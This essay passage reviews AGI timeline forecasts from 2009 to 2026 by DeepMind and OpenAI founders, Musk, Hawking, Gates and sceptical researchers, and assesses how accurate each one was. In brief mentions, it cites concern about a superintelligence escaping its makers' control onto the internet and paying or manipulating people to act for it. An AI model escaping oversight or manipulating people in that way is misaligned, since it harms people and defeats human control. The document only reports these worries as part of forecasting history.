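Legg's range of 2018 to 2036 fits the curve fairly well. He wrote of a "credibility region", which often means the narrowest range that holds the required probability, here 90%. If he meant that, he was only two years off at the late end. His range looks too early when compared with the range that leaves 5% at each end, which starts and ends later than the narrowest one because the curve has a long tail of late dates.

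The forecast is usually summarized as "50% by 2028", a figure from an interview Legg gave to the website LessWrong in 2011, which TIME recounted in a 2023 profile of him. The log-normal gives a similar 57% by 2028. But in the same interview Legg put a 10% chance on AGI arriving after 2050 or never, while the log-normal he restated that December gives less than 1%. Shulman was therefore right to be suspicious of the narrow window. Legg seems to have settled on the most likely decade but not on how wrong he might be.

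### The proto-AGI prediction

In his December 2011 post, Legg also expected to see an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years. This system would have basic vision, hearing, control of movement and language, essentially all of it learned rather than programmed in. It could solve a range of simple problems, including new ones.

By the end of 2019, AI systems had learned some form of each of these abilities. Neural networks recognised objects in photographs and transcribed speech, GPT-2 wrote paragraphs, and OpenAI had trained a robot hand in simulation to turn the faces of a Rubik's cube. The prediction still failed, because it was about a single system, and these were separate programs, none of which could perform the others' tasks.

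DeepMind came closer in May 2022 with Gato, a single network that played Atari games, captioned pictures, held simple conversations and stacked blocks with a robot arm. Gato did not process sound, and it usually needed extra training before it could do an unfamiliar task. Someone might have built a cruder version in 2019, but the laboratories were getting better results from specialised systems and had little reason to try. For a prediction made before AlexNet, it was good about the individual components, but it was at least two and a half years early about when they would be combined in one system.

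The LessWrong interviewer also asked Legg for a milestone that would indicate human-level AI was within five years. Legg suggested a machine that could learn a very wide range of games from what it saw and transfer its understanding between them. Agent57, DeepMind's 2020 Atari program, did not meet this condition because it learned each game from scratch, without using what it had learned in others.

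### Hassabis and the "many decades"

While Legg was telling people 2028, Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, was giving a much later date. Bell (2015), in *Will smart machines out-create us?*, reported that Hassabis told an audience at the British Museum on 4 November 2015 that human-level general AI was "many decades away", though the debate about it should start now. AlphaGo had beaten the European Go champion, Fan Hui, in a private match a month earlier, so Hassabis already knew about his company's biggest result. When DeepMind announced the win in January 2016, Dunham, in *Man vs machine*, quoted him playing down fears about it: "We're still talking about a game here." He added that AlphaGo needed millions of practice games where a human expert needs thousands.

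He had technical reasons to be cautious. Khatchadourian heard him tell the Royal Society in 2015 that DeepMind's system still failed hopelessly at tasks a five-year-old might manage, those that required long-range planning, knowledge of the world or waiting for a reward.

Hassabis described DeepMind as an "Apollo programme" for AI that would solve intelligence, then use it to solve everything else. In an interview at Stanford, he explained that by "solve intelligence" he meant building AGI (McDowell, 2026). AlphaGo was a step along the way. It was not the company's main project, according to *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on how AI will shape the future*, an interview from the week of the match against Lee Sedol.

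In a 2024 podcast with Patel, Hassabis said that he and his co-founders had thought of DeepMind in 2010 as a twenty-year project, and that it was on track. That would put the end of the project in 2030, only 15 years after his British Museum lecture, which is sooner than most people would take "many decades" to mean.

He may have been less confident in 2015 than he later remembered. He told the Stanford audience that success had seemed very improbable in the early years. For what felt like six months (he thought it might have been two), DeepMind's first game-playing program could not win a single point at Pong, and with money running out he wondered whether they had started ten or twenty years too early. The twenty-year plan may also have been a target for the team rather than a median forecast. Or he may have given a distant date to reassure the audience, since Stephen Hawking had recently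 warned that AI could end the human race and a questioner at the lecture brought this up. The record doesn't settle which explanation is right. In any case, the chief executive's public date was not what DeepMind's chief scientist expected.

By May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, Hassabis's forecast was quite different. Fortune (2023) quoted him as telling a Wall Street Journal conference that AGI could be "just a few years, maybe within a decade away".

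### OpenAI in public

OpenAI's founders gave vaguer forecasts. Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, published a two-part essay called *Machine intelligence* in February and March 2015. He called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He wrote that most people in the field felt it was many years off, but that it was sloppy and dangerous to conclude that it would never come. He argued that programs and computers were both improving exponentially and that software able to improve itself would add a further exponential, so progress could look slow for a long time and then turn almost vertical. He gave no date and thought it hard to have strong opinions about whether machine intelligence was ten years away or a hundred.

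That position is consistent, but its claim about timing can't be tested. If progress could look either slow or fast shortly before the curve turns vertical, Altman couldn't have known from anything observed in 2015 where on the curve he was.

OpenAI's founders made the same argument in the statement that introduced it that December. They wrote that AI's history had been full of surprises, so it was hard to predict when human-level AI might come within reach. They wanted a leading research institution to exist by then that would put a good outcome for everyone above its own interests. The case for starting OpenAI required only that AGI might come before people could prepare for it, not that it was near.

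OpenAI's Charter of April 2018 also described the timeline to AGI as uncertain. In it, OpenAI promised that if another project that shared its values and cared about safety came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing and help. It suggested "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger, which implies a median date less than two years away. The Charter did not say who would make that estimate or when the founders expected to reach that point, although Brockman and Sutskever were arguing in talks that year that people should take near-term AGI seriously.

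### OpenAI in private

Elon Musk, a co-founder who left OpenAI's board in 2018, sued the company in 2024, and the two sides released some of their early emails. In his first message to Musk about AI, in May 2015, Altman did not say when he expected human-level AI. He thought it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI and asked whether it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first.

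Sutskever made the most specific forecast in a 2017 email to Musk. He wrote that within three years robotics should be completely solved, AI should prove a long-standing open theorem and consistently win programming competitions, and there should be convincing chatbots. In as little as four years, each overnight experiment could use so much computing power that, given the right algorithm, there would be "an actual chance of waking up to AGI". Finding the algorithm would take another two to four years of experiments in which AI systems competed with each other in simulation. If everything went quickly, this timeline would put AGI between 2023 and 2025. In public, OpenAI's founders said only that the date was hard to predict.

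The three-year predictions did badly. By 2020 robotics was not solved, no AI had proved a famous theorem, and none was winning programming competitions. Chatbots that could convince a wide public arrived at the end of 2022. In September 2025, about five years after Sutskever's deadline, an OpenAI system solved all twelve problems set at the world finals of the main university programming contest. Mowshowitz reported that Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. Robots still can't fold laundry at human speed. Sutskever chose real milestones but expected each of them several years too early. The breakthroughs also came by a different route than he predicted, mostly from language models rather than simulated competition.

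His forecast came with a request for money. OpenAI, Sutskever wrote, needed to go from 600 graphics processors to 5,000 as soon as possible.

Other emails show that the founders chose some of their public positions with investors and recruits in mind. Shortly before OpenAI's launch in 2015, Musk told Altman to announce a funding commitment of $1 billion because $100 million would sound hopeless beside what Google and Facebook were spending. A few weeks after the launch, Sutskever wrote that OpenAI could become less open as it got closer to building AI, but that sharing everything was the right strategy for now, partly "for recruitment purposes". Neither man was discussing when human-level AI would arrive.

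### Microsoft's money and the staff poll

OpenAI set up a for-profit arm in March 2019 because it expected to need billions of dollars for computing. When asked at an event that May how OpenAI would repay investors, Altman said that once it had built a generally intelligent system, it would ask the system to work out how to generate a return, and the audience laughed. In July Microsoft invested $1 billion. Brockman told the Financial Times that OpenAI would spend the money within five years, possibly much faster, and that it aimed to build a system able to run a model the size of a human brain. Nobody knows whether such a model would match a person, so his statement is not a forecast of when AGI would arrive, though a reader could easily take it for one.

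Early in 2020 the journalist Karen Hao published a profile of OpenAI in MIT Technology Review that described an annual vote among employees on when AGI would arrive. Hao reported that the staff saw the vote mostly as a fun way to bond and that their guesses varied widely, but half of them thought AGI was likely within 15 years, or by about 2035.

The experts Zhang and colleagues had surveyed only a few months earlier gave 2060. Zhang and colleagues' definition was stricter than OpenAI's, but that can't explain much of the 25-year gap. Perhaps OpenAI's employees had seen results that outsiders hadn't. They had also chosen to work at a company whose purpose was to build AGI, which few people who expected AGI in 2060 would have done.

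### Evidence, or recruitment and fundraising?

A company that promises AGI has a reason to say it is fairly near, because investors want their money back within a decade or so and researchers want to see the result within their careers. But a date only a year or two away would soon embarrass whoever gave it. A forecast of ten to fifteen years avoids both problems, and OpenAI's staff and Legg gave about that range at various points in the 2010s. Sutskever's email fits this reading, since it gave a rich donor an exciting forecast and asked him for more computing power. Hassabis has made a similar accusation against his competitors. McDowell quotes him as saying in June 2026 that some of his peers are far too certain in public, perhaps for ulterior motives such as raising money.

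Legg's forecast is much harder to explain this way. He had settled on it about ten years before DeepMind existed, when it could not have raised him any money. It didn't help his reputation either. In the comments on the 2009 post, he wrote that most AGI researchers he knew avoided the term in their papers for fear of being taken for cranks, and he told TIME that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had both thought his prediction pretty crazy. When he interviewed job candidates at DeepMind, he brought up how soon AGI might come to see how they reacted, because many found the idea "completely bonkers". He would not have tested candidates this way if he had wanted the forecast to attract them.

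DeepMind's early pitch didn't work especially well either. Hassabis remembers confused venture capitalists and total funding of a couple of million dollars. Hype alone also doesn't explain why he told the public in 2015 that AGI was many decades away. By then, however, Google owned DeepMind, so he had less need to excite investors and more reason to calm people worried by Hawking's warnings about AI. The evidence from OpenAI is mixed, since it gave a donor a short timeline but gave the public none.

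So the founders probably believed their dates in private, but that does not make the dates good evidence. People who expect AGI in fifty years don't usually start companies to build it, so the founders of such companies will tend to expect it sooner, whether or not they are right. Legg's job interviews selected for the same belief among employees. If every founder of an AGI laboratory says fifteen years, that is closer to one opinion than to several independent ones.

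The founders' reasons can be checked, and Legg's hold up best. He based his forecast on trends in computing power and data and on a type of learning method. These turned out roughly as he said, though supercomputers fell short. Anyone could have assessed those premises in 2009 without considering who Legg was or that he was about to found DeepMind. Altman offered much less to test, and Sutskever's tests came out late.

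Recent forecasts by company leaders have been more accurate than the 2017 email. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with what happened over the previous 18 months and found that most groups, including superforecasters and AI experts, had expected slower progress. The main exception was company leaders, who were only slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests reading their "six months" as six to 18 months. This record is a reason to take their forecasts for the next year seriously, but it is weaker evidence about later dates, for which an error of the same proportion could turn five years into fifteen.

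### What they say now

Legg still gives 2028 as his date, but he now distinguishes minimal AGI from full AGI. In an interview with the mathematician Hannah Fry at the end of 2025, covered in The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, he gave even odds of minimal AGI by that year, meaning an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. He expected full AGI, which would also cover exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories and symphonies, three to six years later. He would accept a system as minimal AGI if it passed a comprehensive set of tests and teams of people with full access to its internals then spent months looking for weak points and found none.

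Legg has kept the same date for a long time, but his forecast has changed. The 2009 curve gave a 37% chance that AGI would arrive by 2025 and a 57% chance that it would arrive by 2028. Someone who held that curve and learned only that AGI had not arrived by 2025 would put the chance of its arriving by 2028 at (57 − 37) / (100 − 37), or about 32%. Legg says 50%, so what he has seen since 2009 must have made him more confident, unless "minimal AGI" is an easier target than the "roughly human level" he had in mind then.

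Hassabis has moved his forecast much further. The Chinese news site 澎湃新闻 traced his statements over the year in *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026). In April he thought AGI was very likely within five years and named computing power as the main bottleneck. At Stanford in June he said it would arrive in 2030, give or take a year. In October he told the Wall Street Journal it would take two to three years, which means 2028 or 2029, and said that he kept moving the date closer.

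He also sets a high bar, requiring a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, reports that Hassabis has proposed an "Einstein Test" for it: could a system that knew only the physics available before general relativity come up with the theory? This standard is closer to Legg's full AGI than to his minimal version, and Legg's dates for full AGI run from about 2031 to 2034. Hassabis said "many decades" in 2015, but he now expects the harder target sooner than Legg, who had said 2028.

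In August 2025 Altman told CNBC that AGI was not a very useful term because everyone defines it differently. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, he talked about superintelligence instead and said that early versions of it might be only a couple of years away. OpenAI also aims to have a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028, a narrower goal that will be easier to check.

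## Warnings from Musk, Hawking and Gates, 2014 and 2015

Between May 2014 and March 2015, Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk, Bill Gates and Steve Wozniak warned the public about AI. Their warnings reached far more people than Legg's blog or any survey did. Only Musk gave a deadline, but headlines presented the four as a group, so a reader could easily have concluded that they all expected dangerous machines soon.

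### The warnings without a deadline

The first warning came on 1 May 2014 in *Stephen Hawking*, an article in The Independent by the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. They expected self-driving cars and Siri to look minor beside what "the coming decades" would bring. In the near term they worried about autonomous weapons, in the medium term about economic upheaval, and further ahead about machines that repeatedly improve their own design. They argued that this last stage was possible because no physical law prevents matter from computing better than a brain does, but that argument doesn't indicate when it would happen, and they gave no year. They came closest to a date when they wrote that people would prepare if aliens sent word that they would arrive in a few decades, but that almost nobody was preparing for AI.

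On 2 August 2014 Musk recommended Nick Bostrom's new book, *Superintelligence*, on Twitter and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". The tweet, which Metz (2018) reprints in *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots*, contains no forecast of when AI might become that dangerous.

In December Hawking told the BBC that full AI "could spell the end of the human race", because it would redesign itself ever faster while people evolved slowly. He was answering a question about new software for his speech computer, and he did not say when he expected this to happen. The BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* included only one timeline, from Rollo Carpenter, who created the chatbot Cleverbot. Carpenter expected full AI within the next few decades and thought people would stay in charge of it for "a decently long time".

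Gates took questions on Reddit on 28 January 2015. Quartz's *Bill Gates joins Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking in saying artificial intelligence* reported that he expected machines to do many jobs first without being superintelligent, and to become a concern "a few decades after that". He didn't say when the first stage would begin, so his forecast gave no date for the concern, but it implied that it was at least a few decades away.

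Gates did give a date for narrower abilities in the same session. Design News (2015) quoted him as saying that within ten years computers would be very good at vision, speech and translation, and that robot tasks such as picking fruit or moving a hospital patient would be solved. By January 2025 software could describe photographs, transcribe speech and translate well enough for daily use, as he predicted, but people still picked most fruit by hand and hospital staff still moved patients. The researchers surveyed in 2016 were also too optimistic about robots doing laundry.

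Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak said in March 2015 that computers would take over from humans, "no question", but he gave no year. Fox Business' *3 Things Apple Inc's Co-Founder Steve Wozniak Wants You To Know* quotes him wondering whether people would become gods, family pets or ants. According to Press and Appearances' *Steve Wozniak, the future of AI is scary and very bad* (2015), recent advances had persuaded him to take seriously Ray Kurzweil's forecast that machines would pass human intelligence within a few decades.

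By June he had changed his mind. Fortune (2015) reported that he told a conference in Austin it would be hundreds of years before machines could take over. They would then treat people much like pet dogs, which he now thought would be good for people. His timeline had grown about tenfold in three months, but the reason he gave for losing his fear was that very clever machines would want to preserve nature, which has no bearing on how long they will take to build.

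### Musk's comment on Edge

Musk gave his deadline on Edge, a website where scientists comment on one another's essays. On 14 November 2014 Edge published *The Myth Of AI* by Jaron Lanier (2014), a computer scientist who thought the warnings from Hawking and Musk were misguided. A comment from Musk appeared in reply and soon disappeared. According to IBTimes' *Elon Musk Warns of 'Seriously Dangerous' Artificial Intelligence in 5 Years*, his spokespeople confirmed that he had written it but said he had meant it as a private email to Edge's founder, John Brockman.

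*Musk on AGI Timeframes*, a discussion on the website LessWrong, preserves the text of Musk's warning. He wrote that AI, excluding narrow AI, was progressing at a pace "close to exponential". He put "the risk of something seriously dangerous happening" in "the five year timeframe", or "10 years at most", which meant by November 2019, or November 2024 at the latest.

Musk's evidence was what he had seen privately. He wrote that without "direct exposure to groups like Deepmind", "you have no idea how fast" the field was moving. He had invested in DeepMind, so he knew more than most people. One participant in the LessWrong discussion guessed that Musk had been talking to Shane Legg.

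But Legg's forecast was more cautious. The log-normal curve that fits his 2009 dates gives about a 4% chance of human-level AI by 2019 and 30% by 2024. Hassabis was telling audiences a year later that human-level AI was many decades away. The forecasts of DeepMind's founders therefore give little support to Musk's "10 years at most", unless he meant a danger from something well short of human-level AI.

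The rest of Musk's comment suggests that he didn't. He went on to say that the leading companies believed they could control "digital superintelligences" and keep bad ones from "escaping into the Internet". The natural test is whether a general AI system had got out of its makers' control and done serious damage by November 2024, and none had.

Some LessWrong readers preferred a much broader test. One thought the forecast would come true if bots eliminated a tenth of all jobs and caused unrest, or if programs became so good at passing for people that they ruined anonymous communication online. Others replied that these were ordinary problems of technology that ordinary policy should deal with. The broad test also fits badly with Musk's remark that he was not talking about narrow AI, and if any serious harm involving software counts, the forecast could hardly have failed.

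The word "risk" is also ambiguous. Musk may have meant that something dangerous would happen within ten years, or only that there was a real chance of it. He never gave a number, but if he meant a 90% chance by 2024, his Brier score is 0.81, which is very bad, while a 10% chance would give him 0.01. A 10% chance would not have been an unusual forecast, because the most cited AI researchers in Müller and Bostrom's survey also saw a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2024. But "10 years at most" suggests that he expected the event, and on that reading the forecast was wrong.

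One LessWrong reader proposed a bet that would have forced Musk to be clearer. The reader would pay Musk $100 immediately, and Musk would pay back a very large sum if there was no AGI in ten years. Because Musk would be paid first, he couldn't refuse on the grounds that money would be worthless to him if he was right. Nobody seems to have offered him the bet.

### The Puerto Rico conference and its letter

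The Future of Life Institute, a new nonprofit concerned with risks from technology, held a private conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. The institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists all three founders of DeepMind among the organisers. The institute kept the press out and promised not to share anyone's talk without permission. Hassabis and Tom Mitchell were among the speakers in a session titled "Creating human-level AI: how and when?" Musk and Bostrom spoke that afternoon in a session on whether an intelligence explosion was science or fiction.

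The institute also asked the AI researchers there when they saw at least a 50% chance of human-level AI. The median answer was 2045, and some guessed hundreds of years or more, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Top Myths About Advanced AI*. The institute's summary gives neither the number of replies nor the exact question, so the result deserves less weight than the surveys, though it is close to Müller and Bostrom's. The attendees had chosen to spend a weekend on the future of AI, yet their median date was 21 years later than the latest date Musk had given.

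The open letter from the same effort, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), gives no date for human-level AI. It says AI research is "progressing steadily" and recommends work on making systems reliable and useful to society. Its strongest sentence is "our AI systems must do what we want them to do", and it doesn't mention extinction or superintelligence. The letter had just over 70 signatures when CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) announced it on 11 January, and the total later passed 11,000.

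Hawking, Musk and Wozniak signed the letter, as did Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Yann LeCun and, despite his doubts about superintelligence, Oren Etzioni. Someone could agree with every sentence whether they expected human-level AI in ten years or two hundred. This helps explain why so many people signed, and it means that a signature is not evidence of when someone expected human-level AI.

### The replies

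In his essay, Lanier discussed the argument that understanding of the brain is growing exponentially and so will soon be complete. He called this absurd because nobody knows how much is left to understand, and a traveller who doesn't know the distance can't work out the arrival time from the speed. The same objection applies to Musk's "close to exponential" comment, and Musk also did not say what quantity was growing.

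The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that had worried about superintelligence for longer than almost anyone, agreed with the critics in rejecting the idea that AI progress was exponential. In *Three misconceptions in Edge.org’s conversation on “The Myth of AI”* (2014), MIRI argued that most branches of AI had no good measure of progress to plot. It added that Bostrom and many of its own staff expected human-level AI later than the most-cited researchers did.

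Lanier also doubted that AI was the real danger. He imagined a swarm of cheap assassination drones, controlled first by teenagers or terrorists and then by an AI program. The deaths would be the same either way, so he wanted society to control the drones. This is a good argument about the kind of programs that existed in 2014, but it works less well against superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute pointed out that a superintelligence would need only an internet connection and could pay or manipulate people to act for it.

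Many researchers complained that the famous people warning about AI did not build it. Metz describes a conference in March 2018 at which Etzioni said that the people on Musk's side were philosophers, social scientists and writers, and that among AI scientists the worry was "very much a fringe argument". The complaint is a fair reason to ignore Musk's date, because although he had seen demonstrations and talked to founders, he gave no technical account of how the remaining problems would be solved in ten years. Hawking and Wozniak gave no technical account either.

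It is less convincing as a description of everyone who was worried. Russell, who wrote the May 2014 article with Hawking, co-wrote the standard AI textbook, and Legg ran research at a leading laboratory. Some AI researchers also disagreed with Hawking for reasons unrelated to dates. HuffPost's *Microsoft Research Chief Says AI Is No Threat* quotes Eric Horvitz, the head of Microsoft Research, who also signed the open letter, as saying of losing control of AI, "I fundamentally don't think that's going to happen".

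The best defence of the warnings was that they did not depend on human-level AI being near. MIRI did not expect AGI in the next decade or two, but it wanted more research on AI safety because it thought the problem would take several decades to solve. If the work takes thirty years and human-level AI arrives in 2045, the work has to start by 2015. The Future of Life Institute compared modest spending on safety research to home insurance, which people buy without believing that their house will burn down.

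This argument is sound, but it assumes that early research will be useful. Etzioni objected in 2018 that existing systems were too limited to justify much worry about superintelligence, and Andrew Ng of the Chinese technology company Baidu had compared such fears to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. If human-level AI was two centuries away, researchers in 2015 could not have known what kind of system they were trying to make safe. The value of early research therefore depends partly on the date. With a median forecast of 2045 and wide disagreement around it, some early work was a reasonable bet. That justifies the letter and the undated warnings, but not Musk's comment, which committed him to a near date.

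### Musk's later dates

Musk kept warning about AI after 2015, and he later began to predict when AGI would arrive. For a while he said 2029. In April 2024 he told the head of Norway's sovereign wealth fund that AI would be smarter than any one human "probably around the end of next year", and smarter than all humans within five years. Morris (2024), in *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year*, noted that his forecasts often come too early, especially for things he is selling. He had promised self-driving Teslas for years and flights to Mars by 2024. When he gave the interview, he was also trying to raise billions of dollars for his AI company, xAI, which gave him a reason to sound optimistic that he didn't have in 2014.

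Musk's end-of-2025 deadline has passed. "Smarter" is vague, but a system smarter than any one human should at least match a very good professional at most desk work. In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel about AGI at roughly that level. Even assuming AGI would arrive this century, the median expert gave only a 25% chance that it would arrive by 2039. Those experts may be far too cautious about the future, but they evidently did not think AGI already existed.

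Musk next predicted AGI by the end of 2026, although he gave Grok 5, a planned xAI model, only about a 10% chance of achieving it. With less than a month left, AI systems still can't do all the mental work a person can. He also predicted that AI would be smarter than every human on earth by April 2029.

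## Leading researchers who said general AI was far off, 2015 to 2019

Ng's joke about Mars and Etzioni's complaint about philosophers were part of a wider reply to Musk and Hawking. Between 2015 and 2019, several leading researchers argued that general AI was far off, that current methods would not lead to it, and that worrying about it now was a waste of time. People often treated these claims as one, but none implies another. For example, in IEEE Spectrum's *Human-Level AI Is Right Around the Corner—or Hundreds of Years Away* (2017), the psychologist Gary Marcus guessed that machines would need 20 to 50 years to read and reason about new situations as fluently as people. He thought current techniques were too weak for hard problems in language and common sense, but he expected better ones.

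### Ng and the supply of labelled data

Andrew Ng had built AI systems at Google before he became Baidu's chief scientist. When a reporter for Splinter's *The case against killer robots* asked whether he foresaw sentient AI in 40 years, he replied that human-level AI would need "significantly different algorithms and ideas". He cited English-to-Chinese translation systems, which had processed nearly every text that existed in both languages, far more than anyone could read in a lifetime, yet were much worse than human translators who had seen a fraction of it. He concluded that people must learn in a very different way.

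Shane Legg had drawn the opposite conclusion from a similar fact, expecting that training on more than a lifetime's data would eventually lead to AGI. Ng was right that data alone was not enough, since he could point to a system that had passed this threshold and still performed poorly. But new network designs and larger models made machine translation good within a few years. Those models still need far more text than a person does, so a machine evidently doesn't have to learn as efficiently as a person to do the same task.

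Ng's other technical reason was that deep learning relied mostly on labelled data. In supervised learning, a network trains on examples paired with the right answer, such as photographs with captions. Ng wrote in *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat* that almost all the economic and social value of deep learning still came from this method, and that the supply of labelled data limited it. He was excited about unsupervised learning, which doesn't need labels, but said nobody could predict when a breakthrough would come.

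This described the bottleneck well, but researchers soon overcame it. Language models such as GPT-3 don't need labeled data because they learn by predicting the next word in existing text, where the correct answer is already on the page.

Ng's admission about breakthroughs also undercuts his dates, because nobody can know that an unpredictable breakthrough is centuries away. He told Splinter that AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years, and that he didn't know. His technical points supported the claim that the methods of 2015 were inadequate, but not his estimate of hundreds of years.

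Ng's Mars comparison was about whether to work on the problem now. He said he saw nothing productive to do about such a remote danger, and he thought job losses deserved the attention instead. Higginbotham (2016), in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*, reported that Ng made the same comparison at a conference but admitted that robots might one day be clever enough to worry about. He later told the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017) that hype about evil AI was being used to cover up the issue of jobs.

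Ng usually described the danger as AI becoming sentient or turning evil, but this was not what the people he was answering feared most. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, and Stuart Russell wrote in MIT Technology Review that the risk came from a system more intelligent than the people who had specified its objectives. Such a system could do great harm without malice. Russell also answered Ng's Mars comparison in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, writing that AI research was more like a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe there. Ng's version assumes that nobody is trying to get to Mars soon, but DeepMind and OpenAI existed to build AGI.

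### Etzioni, Feigenbaum and the missing evidence

In The New Yorker's profile of Bostrom, Edward Feigenbaum called AI "eons away" and said it was "ridiculous to talk about such things so early". He had pioneered expert systems, programs that encode specialists' knowledge as rules, and had seen the enthusiasm for them collapse.

Oren Etzioni made a more careful argument in the same article. He accepted that general AI was possible, and thought most computer scientists would see no reason it shouldn't happen within a million years. The disagreement was about the rate of progress, and he wanted people who expected general AI soon to show him evidence. He had once written a short paper on the philosophical questions, but decided the problem was too remote to think about productively.

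Etzioni thought it was reasonable to consider malevolent AI over a period of 50 or 100 years or more. He told Inverse that programmers still had to work out how to turn narrow, highly engineered systems into one that could handle a broad range of tasks. One test of breadth was an eighth-grade science exam, which AI systems then routinely failed. In September 2019, Aristo, a program from his institute, scored over 90% on the multiple-choice questions of such an exam.

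A lack of evidence counts against a claim only if some evidence would have appeared had the claim been true. Etzioni dealt with this in February 2020 by naming the signs he would expect to see, which he compared to canaries in a coal mine. According to *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, they were:

- AI that formulates its own learning problems
- fully self-driving cars
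- AI doctors
- success at limited versions of the Turing test, such as Winograd schemas, in which a program must use common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to

He thought that a machine able to pass the full Turing test would come too late to serve as a warning.

This was an improvement on "show me the evidence" because it told people what to look for. A reply on LessWrong, *Response to Oren Etzioni's "How to know if artificial intelligence is about to destroy civilization"*, agreed that some of these would be real signs but objected, much as MIRI had, that people who waited for them might start preparing too late. The reply compared waiting to withholding money from disease control until an epidemic has begun. A reader commented that one of the signs was already starting to appear, because GPT-2 had raised the best score on Winograd schemas from 63% to 71%, compared with about 92%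 for people.

### Brooks on how forecasters go wrong

The roboticist Rodney Brooks had been in AI since 1976, had run MIT's largest laboratory and had co-founded iRobot, which makes robot vacuum cleaners. He believed that AGI was possible in principle, though he wondered whether people were clever enough to build it. Brooks (2017) listed seven errors that he thought made forecasters expect too much too soon:

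- They overestimate a technology in the short run and underestimate it in the long run, as the futurist Roy Amara had observed. The US nearly cancelled GPS several times before it became indispensable.
- They treat future technology as magic. Nobody knows how to build AGI, so nobody knows its limits, and people can credit it with any power they like.
- They infer general competence from a single performance. A person who labels a photograph "people playing Frisbee in a park" also knows that a Frisbee isn't food. The image-labelling programs of 2017 did not.
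- They are misled by what Marvin Minsky called suitcase words, such as "learn", which pack together many different abilities.
- They assume exponential growth will continue. The storage on a $400 iPod doubled every year from 10 gigabytes in 2003 to 160 in 2007. On that trend it would have reached about 160,000 by 2017, when the best iPod had 128.
- They imagine, as Hollywood does, that one invention will arrive in a world that is otherwise unchanged.
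- They expect deployment to be quick. Brooks had seen factories still running a version of Windows from 1990.

Brooks's point about competence is the strongest, because it explains why people can misjudge a system after seeing it do something impressive. His point about deployment matters for jobs but not for when somebody could first build human-level AI. On exponentials, he said that deep learning's success was an isolated event that took thirty years of work, and that no law determined when the next one would come. That is true of ideas but less true of computing power, since AlexNet's creators had expected their results to improve with faster chips alone.

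All but the first of these errors lead mainly to dates that are too early, so avoiding them would make a forecast later, though it is unclear by how much. Brooks's own dates were very late. In 2017, IEEE Spectrum asked him when computers would be as capable as the brain. He changed the question to when they would be recognisably as intelligent *and as conscious* as people, and answered that it would take well over 100 years, perhaps many hundreds. This is a harder target than human-level AI as most forecasters defined it, since a machine could do all of a person's work without being conscious.

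In *AGI Has Been Delayed*, a blog post from May 2019, Brooks said he wished he had given Martin Ford 2300 instead of 2200 as his date for AGI. He argued that AGI cannot arrive before self-driving cars, because an AGI should be able to drive a car. Chris Urmson, who had led Google's self-driving project, expected self-driving cars to take "30 to 50 years". Brooks concluded that AGI must be further away than that, and he thought it was much further.

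Brooks's argument is valid, but its premises are weaker than they look. A reader pointed out that Urmson expected small deployments within five years, and that the 30 to 50 years referred to how long the cars would take to spread. Brooks replied that early services would cover only limited areas, so they would not show that a car could drive anywhere. He may be right about Urmson, but a forecast of how long cars will take to spread through a country is mostly about deployment, which Brooks had warned people not to confuse with invention. The argument also assumes that AGI must be able to drive, which OpenAI's definition does not require because it covers only *most* economically valuable work.

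### Jordan, Marcus and Chollet on the method

Michael Jordan, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, objected to the goal of human-level AI as well as to the forecasts. In his April 2018 essay, *Artificial Intelligence — The Revolution Hasn't Happened Yet*, he distinguished "human-imitative AI" from systems that extend human abilities and from networks of data and devices that support daily life. He thought researchers were very far from human-imitative AI, and that achieving it would not solve the problems of the other two.

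Jordan's example was an ultrasound during his wife's pregnancy. A geneticist saw white spots around the baby's heart and said they raised the risk of Down syndrome. Jordan found that the statistics came from a British study done a decade earlier on a machine with lower resolution, and he suspected that the new machine was showing more white spots. Preventing the mistake required only a system that kept track of where data came from, not a human-like machine. The example is a good reason to work on problems other than human-like AI, but it is little evidence of when human-level AI will arrive.

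Marcus's paper *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (January 2018) listed ten limits of deep learning. Their common theme was that a network does well on examples similar to its training data and badly on ones that differ from it. Marcus argued that more data would not be enough, because the world keeps producing new situations. He wanted researchers to keep using neural networks but combine them with systems that manipulate symbols according to rules.

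Defenders of deep learning could reply that Marcus was describing the networks of 2018, and that nobody had proved larger ones would have the same faults. He had given reasons to expect trouble, but researchers would have to test larger networks to find out how much of it remained.

François Chollet, a Google engineer who created the popular deep learning library Keras, thought researchers were measuring the wrong thing. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (November 2019), he argued that skill at a task is not evidence of intelligence, because a developer can buy skill with enough training data or build it in by hand. A program that has played millions of games of chess may beat someone who has played a hundred, but the person may still be better at learning. Chollet therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Leaving out the details of his formula,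 it is roughly

intelligence ≈ average over tasks of [difficulty of generalising / (built-in knowledge + experience)]

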